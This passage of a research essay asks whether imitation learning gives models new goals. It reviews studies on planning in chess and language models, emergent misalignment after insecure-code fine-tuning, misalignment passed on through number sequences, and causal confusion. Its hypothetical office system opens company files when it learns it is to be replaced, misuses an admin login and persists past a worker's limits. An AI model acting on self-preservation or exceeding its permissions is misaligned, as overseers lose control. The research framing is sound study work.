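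The result supports Krueger's claim that an imitator of planners may come to plan. It does not suggest that the network acquired a new goal, since the search is designed to find winning moves and the look-ahead helps the network choose them. The look-ahead may not come only from copying moves, because the network also learns to predict who will win.

### Where the copy departs from the search

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, checked which move the network would play if its calculation stopped at each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which the network ranked the winning move first at some layer but ended up choosing a different one. Its look-ahead worked normally in these puzzles. Most of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. After they adjusted its internal numbers to put less weight on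 safety, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

The search used as the demonstrator in training was also run on the same positions, and on average it put 93.1% of its weight on the winning move. These positions probably never came up in training. The network had learned from ordinary games that safe moves are usually best, and it applied that rule here even though the search would not.

The imitator's mistakes therefore followed a pattern, clustering in unusual positions and tending in the same direction, even though the network contained the right answer. This is evidence against the view that imitation errors are harmless noise. But Sandmann and colleagues tested individual puzzles, so they didn't show that the network would find another way to keep its king safe if the first failed. A habit applied too broadly is enough to explain the results, without assuming that the network acquired a new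 goal.

*Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) gives two further reasons why the copy might play badly. The search's choices are only a rough guide to the best move for a player who can't search. The weaker copy also reaches positions that the training games don't cover, as imitators often do.

### Planning a few words ahead

Language models offer weaker evidence of planning. To write "an accountant", a model has to select the noun before it writes the article. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, tested this with sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". They count a model as planning only if an internal representation of a later word causes the model to produce that word and also shapes the words before it.

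Researchers tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion weights. The two smallest always wrote "a", and only the largest reliably wrote "an" when it should. Switching off the features that represented the noun that would follow made the models worse at choosing "an". In rhyming couplets, the larger models chose a rhyme without planning the words before it. The researchers could often make these models end a line on a different rhyme, but the earlier words did not lead up to it any better.

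Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, looked at larger models. They could often read the coming rhyme from a model's internal state at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. But replacing that state changed the rhyme only in Gemma-3-27B, where it worked up to 63% of the time. Other models, including one with 70 billion weights, kept referring back to the last word of the first line. *What's the plan?* (2026), by contrast, reports evidence of implicit planning in 23 models, including effects on the words before the rhyme. The findings may be compatible, because a model that keeps referring back to the first line's last word could still choose words that lead up to a rhyme.

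Hanna and Ameisen suggest that training on recorded text gives a model little reason to plan. If it wrongly predicts "a", it still continues from the "an" in the recorded text. A model that learns by reinforcement from its own outputs has to deal with the consequences of its mistakes. If this is right, pure imitators may plan less than the leading chatbots do, and planning in a chatbot may not have come from imitation. The plans in these experiments covered only the next few words of a sentence or poem.

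### Playing better than the demonstrators

An imitator can also outperform everyone it copied. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained three models to predict the next move in human chess games from Lichess. The models were trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500, respectively. At a very low sampling temperature, the first two played at a rating of about 1500, well above any player they had learned from.

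Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses. At a temperature of 1, the model uses its learned probabilities unchanged, and lower temperatures favour the likeliest action. Suppose 40% of players find the best move in some position, and the other 60% are split evenly among six blunders. At a temperature of 1, a perfect copy of the group plays the best move 40% of the time. At 0.5 it does so 73% of the time, and near zero it almost always does, because lowering the temperature works like taking a vote among the players.

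Zhang and colleagues prove that a model that imitates its players perfectly and samples at a temperature of 1 can't outperform the best of them if each move is equally likely to have come from any player, because its expected score is then the average of theirs. Lowering the temperature helps only if the players make different mistakes. The model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not outperform them, perhaps because stronger players' moves varied less.

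The players were trying to win, and the model played better toward that same goal by removing some of their blunders. Zhang and colleagues say that their results show only the removal of errors and offer no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of a human expert.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, describe two other ways to outperform the demonstrators. A model can learn which demonstrator to follow on each subject, or combine facts known to different demonstrators. They trained models on text about invented people and places, written by simulated experts with known gaps and errors. When 100 experts each knew only 20% of the facts and made independent errors, a model answered over 80% of questions correctly at low temperature. The experiments measured only whether answers were correct, so they too show only an increase in ability.

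But lowering the temperature means the system no longer imitates exactly, so the error bounds no longer apply to it directly. In the office example, lowering the temperature would mostly eliminate a random 0.5% chance of opening the company's files, but it wouldn't stop a system that opens them whenever someone plans to replace it, because opening them is then the most likely action.

Sampling at a temperature near zero could also remove one of the worker's limits. If she calls a client again after 60% of refusals and otherwise gives up, there is only a 0.6% chance that she is still calling after ten refusals. At a temperature near zero, the system always calls again, so it continues long after she would have stopped, even though no error in training caused this.

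### Bad code and bad characters

The experiments that come closest to showing new goals involve fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. In 2025, Jan Betley and others fine-tuned OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to some unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

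*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect did not arise when the training examples contained secure code, or when they contained the same insecure code but the requests asked for it for educational purposes. The second control is the most informative part of the study because it shows that writing insecure code isn't enough to make a model malicious. What the code implies about its author seems to matter. Someone who gives insecure code to a student who asked for it is being helpful, but someone who slips it into a stranger's program may be malicious.

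Such a clue could be strong evidence for a Bayesian learner that assumes one author wrote all the answers. If a saboteur is 1% more likely than a careless programmer to write each answer, 6,000 answers favour the saboteur by a factor of about 10^26. The clue disappears if the requests ask for insecure code. Real models are less decisive, since the fine-tuned ones did not answer maliciously every time.

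Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect with bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. Subtly wrong advice led to slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. They looked for internal features that had become more active after fine-tuning and found one that they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening it could cause misalignment in the original model, and weakening it could suppress misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Training a misaligned model on about 200 harmless examples was enough to reverse the effect of the insecure code.

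Later work supports the idea that the model already contained the bad character before fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies the relevant internal directions before any misaligned model exists, which makes it harder to argue that fine-tuning created them. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for text that activated such features in four open models, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Strengthening a single feature caused an aligned model to give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time.

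The loss of earlier safety training can't fully explain the misalignment that follows narrow training, though it may contribute in ordinary chatbots. The subtitle of *Re-Emergent Misalignment* suggests this rival explanation, but Wang and colleagues found about as much misalignment after fine-tuning a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests.

The evidence favours the view that the model inferred a goal its demonstrator could plausibly have had, but the inference was probably wrong. The demonstrator was usually another language model instructed to give bad answers, and nothing suggests that it had the goal of ruling the world. The malicious character is therefore copied from characters in the web text and was absent from the demonstrator that produced the fine-tuning examples. An office system trained on a worker who often forgets to lock shared folders could likewise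 infer that she meant harm and continue her work as a saboteur would.

Low error on the fine-tuning data wouldn't reveal this, because a saboteur and an obedient model can write the same insecure code. The experiments mostly measured answers to single questions. An answer in which a model says it would seize power doesn't show that it would work towards power over many steps, as the definition of a novel goal requires. The effect was also weaker with natural human-written data, where Wang and colleagues saw broad misalignment only when fine-tuning had made the model slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

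### Traits that pass through numbers

An imitator can also pick up a trait that its demonstrations don't visibly contain, an effect that Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) call subliminal learning. In their paper, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, the demonstrator was a small version of GPT-4.1 instructed to love owls. It wrote sequences of numbers, and the researchers trained a copy of the model, without the instructions, on 10,000 of them. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training. Training on numbers from a model with no such instructions had no comparable effect.

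Misalignment passed from demonstrator to imitator in the same way. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code, had it write number sequences, and removed any that contained numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A fresh copy of GPT-4.1 trained on the remaining sequences gave misaligned answers about 10% of the time. The rate was about 8% when the copy trained instead on the demonstrator's correct solutions to school mathematics problems, after the researchers had filtered out any sign of misalignment. It stayed below 1% when the demonstrator had been fine-tuned on secure code or on insecure code written for teaching.

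The trait passed from teacher to student when both models began with the same weights, but largely failed to otherwise. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which reportedly share an origin, could pass traits to each other. Showing a model the number sequences in its prompt, without training it on them, never passed on the trait, which suggests that the student didn't work out the teacher's preference by reading the numbers.

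A model with two weights, a and b, shows how this can happen. Its number output is a + b, and its liking for owls is b. Training the teacher to like owls raises b by 0.1, which also raises its number output by 0.1. A student with the same starting weights is then trained to copy only the number output. This training adjusts both weights equally, so a and b each rise by 0.05. The student's liking for owls therefore rises by 0.05, although it was trained only on numbers. If the number output had not depended on b, the student's liking for owls would not have changed.

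Cloud and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose the teacher and student start with identical weights and the teacher takes one small training step, which changes its weights by Δ. Let J be the matrix that describes how the outputs on the student's data respond to each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student reduces the squared difference, its first step is in the direction JᵀJΔ, where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. The inner product of this step with Δ is

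Δ · JᵀJΔ = ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

The student therefore never moves against the teacher's change, and almost always moves partly in the same direction. A small enough step in that direction also improves the student on the task the teacher was learning. The theorem doesn't give the size of the improvement after full training.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) challenges how general the effect is in language models. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones fixed. The paper concentrates on open models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. If the effect depends on LoRA, it is less of a concern for developers who train all of a model's weights. But Cloud and colleagues found a similar effect in a simple network for recognizing handwritten digits, so LoRA is unlikely to explain every case.

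In these experiments, the imitator acquired a trait its demonstrator had, so the goal was not new. The finding is more relevant to whether checking the demonstrations can make imitation safe. It doesn't apply directly to a system that copies people, since no person shares its starting weights. But if the company trained each new office system on the previous system's emails, a bad trait could pass from one version to the next through emails that looked normal.

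### Copying the wrong cause

Some failures look purposeful even though the imitator has only learned the wrong cause for the demonstrator's actions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) calls this error causal misidentification. It can occur because the recordings show what the demonstrator saw and did, but not which observations caused the actions.

*CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of a robot that learns to make coffee from demonstrations in which the cup always stands next to a bowl. The robot may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl. If it does, it makes no mistakes until someone moves the bowl, and then it reaches for the wrong place.

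In a common version of the problem, the imitator relies on its own last action. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem. A driver who is braking now was probably braking a moment ago, so repeating the last action predicts most of a recording well. A car that follows this rule may stop at a red light and stay there after the light turns green. This doesn't show that the car has a goal of staying where it is. The robots that hovered over a table leg had a similar fault.

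The remedies for these problems would make little sense if a hidden goal were the cause. The 2019 paper trained a policy to work with many possible sets of causes, then used trials in the environment to choose among them, but tested this only in simplified settings. *GABRIL* (2025) uses recordings of where people look to guide the imitator's attention to what matters.

The line between confusion about the cause and a novel goal is less clear than these examples suggest. A robot that follows the bowl wherever the bowl goes adjusts to changed circumstances, much like the maze agent that heads for red things. A further test would be to block the robot's usual path to the bowl. If it takes another route that its demonstrators never showed it, confusion about the cause no longer fully describes its behaviour.

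### Why the agents of 2026 don't settle the question

Developers trained the leading AI agents of 2026 by reinforcement learning as well as imitation, so when an agent breaks rules to achieve something nobody asked for, we can't tell from the incident which stage of training was responsible. The agent might have copied a human drive, learned that breaking rules earned reward, or become better at pursuing an aim it already had. A lack of misbehaviour would be no easier to interpret, since later training might have removed a goal that imitation had produced.

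Reinforcement learning alone can misalign a model that has already learned to imitate. Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini, a reasoning model, for bad answers. It became broadly misaligned even though it received only a score for each answer and had no examples to copy. Some of its written reasoning mentioned taking on a "bad boy" persona. The model may have learned this persona through imitation and then adopted it because of the reward.

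Most of the experiments on language models have the same limitation:

| Network | Training besides copying or prediction | What researchers tested |
|---|---|---|
| Leela's network | None | Single chess moves |
| The *Transcendence* models | None | Chess games |
| Qwen-3 | Chat training | Words in sentences and couplets |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | Chat and safety training | Mostly answers to single questions |

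The networks trained only to copy or predict are chess models, while those that can do office work have also had other kinds of training. The models in Tice and colleagues' study of pretraining text had no reinforcement learning, but they only answered multiple-choice questions.

Comparing a model before and after reinforcement learning would help, but it might not be enough. If only the later version broke rules, the earlier one might have had the same goal but lacked the skill to carry out a plan.

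### The missing experiment

None of these studies tests whether a capable system trained only by imitation steers towards outcomes its demonstrators would not seek. Such an experiment would need a demonstrator that researchers can run in any situation to see what it would do. A planning program would be suitable, for example one that runs a simulated office, gathers money for projects, stops once it has enough, and uses an administrator's login only for repairs.

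The experiment could then go as follows:

1. Train several networks from scratch on recordings of the program, with no reward and no selection based on results. Vary how often the recordings show the program reaching its limit, from never to quite often.
2. Check that each network copies the program closely in ordinary situations.
3. Put the network in situations that the recordings lack, such as having a new login or finding a plan to replace it, and run the program from exactly the same point.
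4. When the network does something the program would not, block that action and see whether it tries another way to reach the same result.
5. Repeat the tests on a network that the researchers have deliberately trained to have a hidden goal, to find out whether the tests would detect one.

The comparison has to allow for ordinary mistakes. Suppose a network departs from the program in 0.3% of decisions, and one in 100 random departures would be a misuse of the login. In 1,000 staged decisions, we would expect about 0.03 misuses by chance. Twelve would be far too many for random error to explain, though a habit like Leela's preference for safe moves might still explain them. If the researchers blocked the first route and the network then found a second, mainly when the misuse would help it gather more money, a novel goal would be the better explanation.

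A positive result would show that imitation alone can produce a goal the demonstrators lack, and the variation in the recordings would show how much evidence of a limit a network needs to learn it. A negative result would be harder to extend to larger systems. It would be most reassuring if the networks planned well, the tests detected the deliberately trained network, and the number of purposeful departures did not rise as the networks grew.

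Sandmann and colleagues came closest to this when they ran Leela's search on the positions its copy got wrong. Their method could extend to whole games, with the copy and the search each playing on from the same unusual position. But a chess program can't open files or gather money, so the test would provide little evidence about what an imitator of people would do with powers those people never had.
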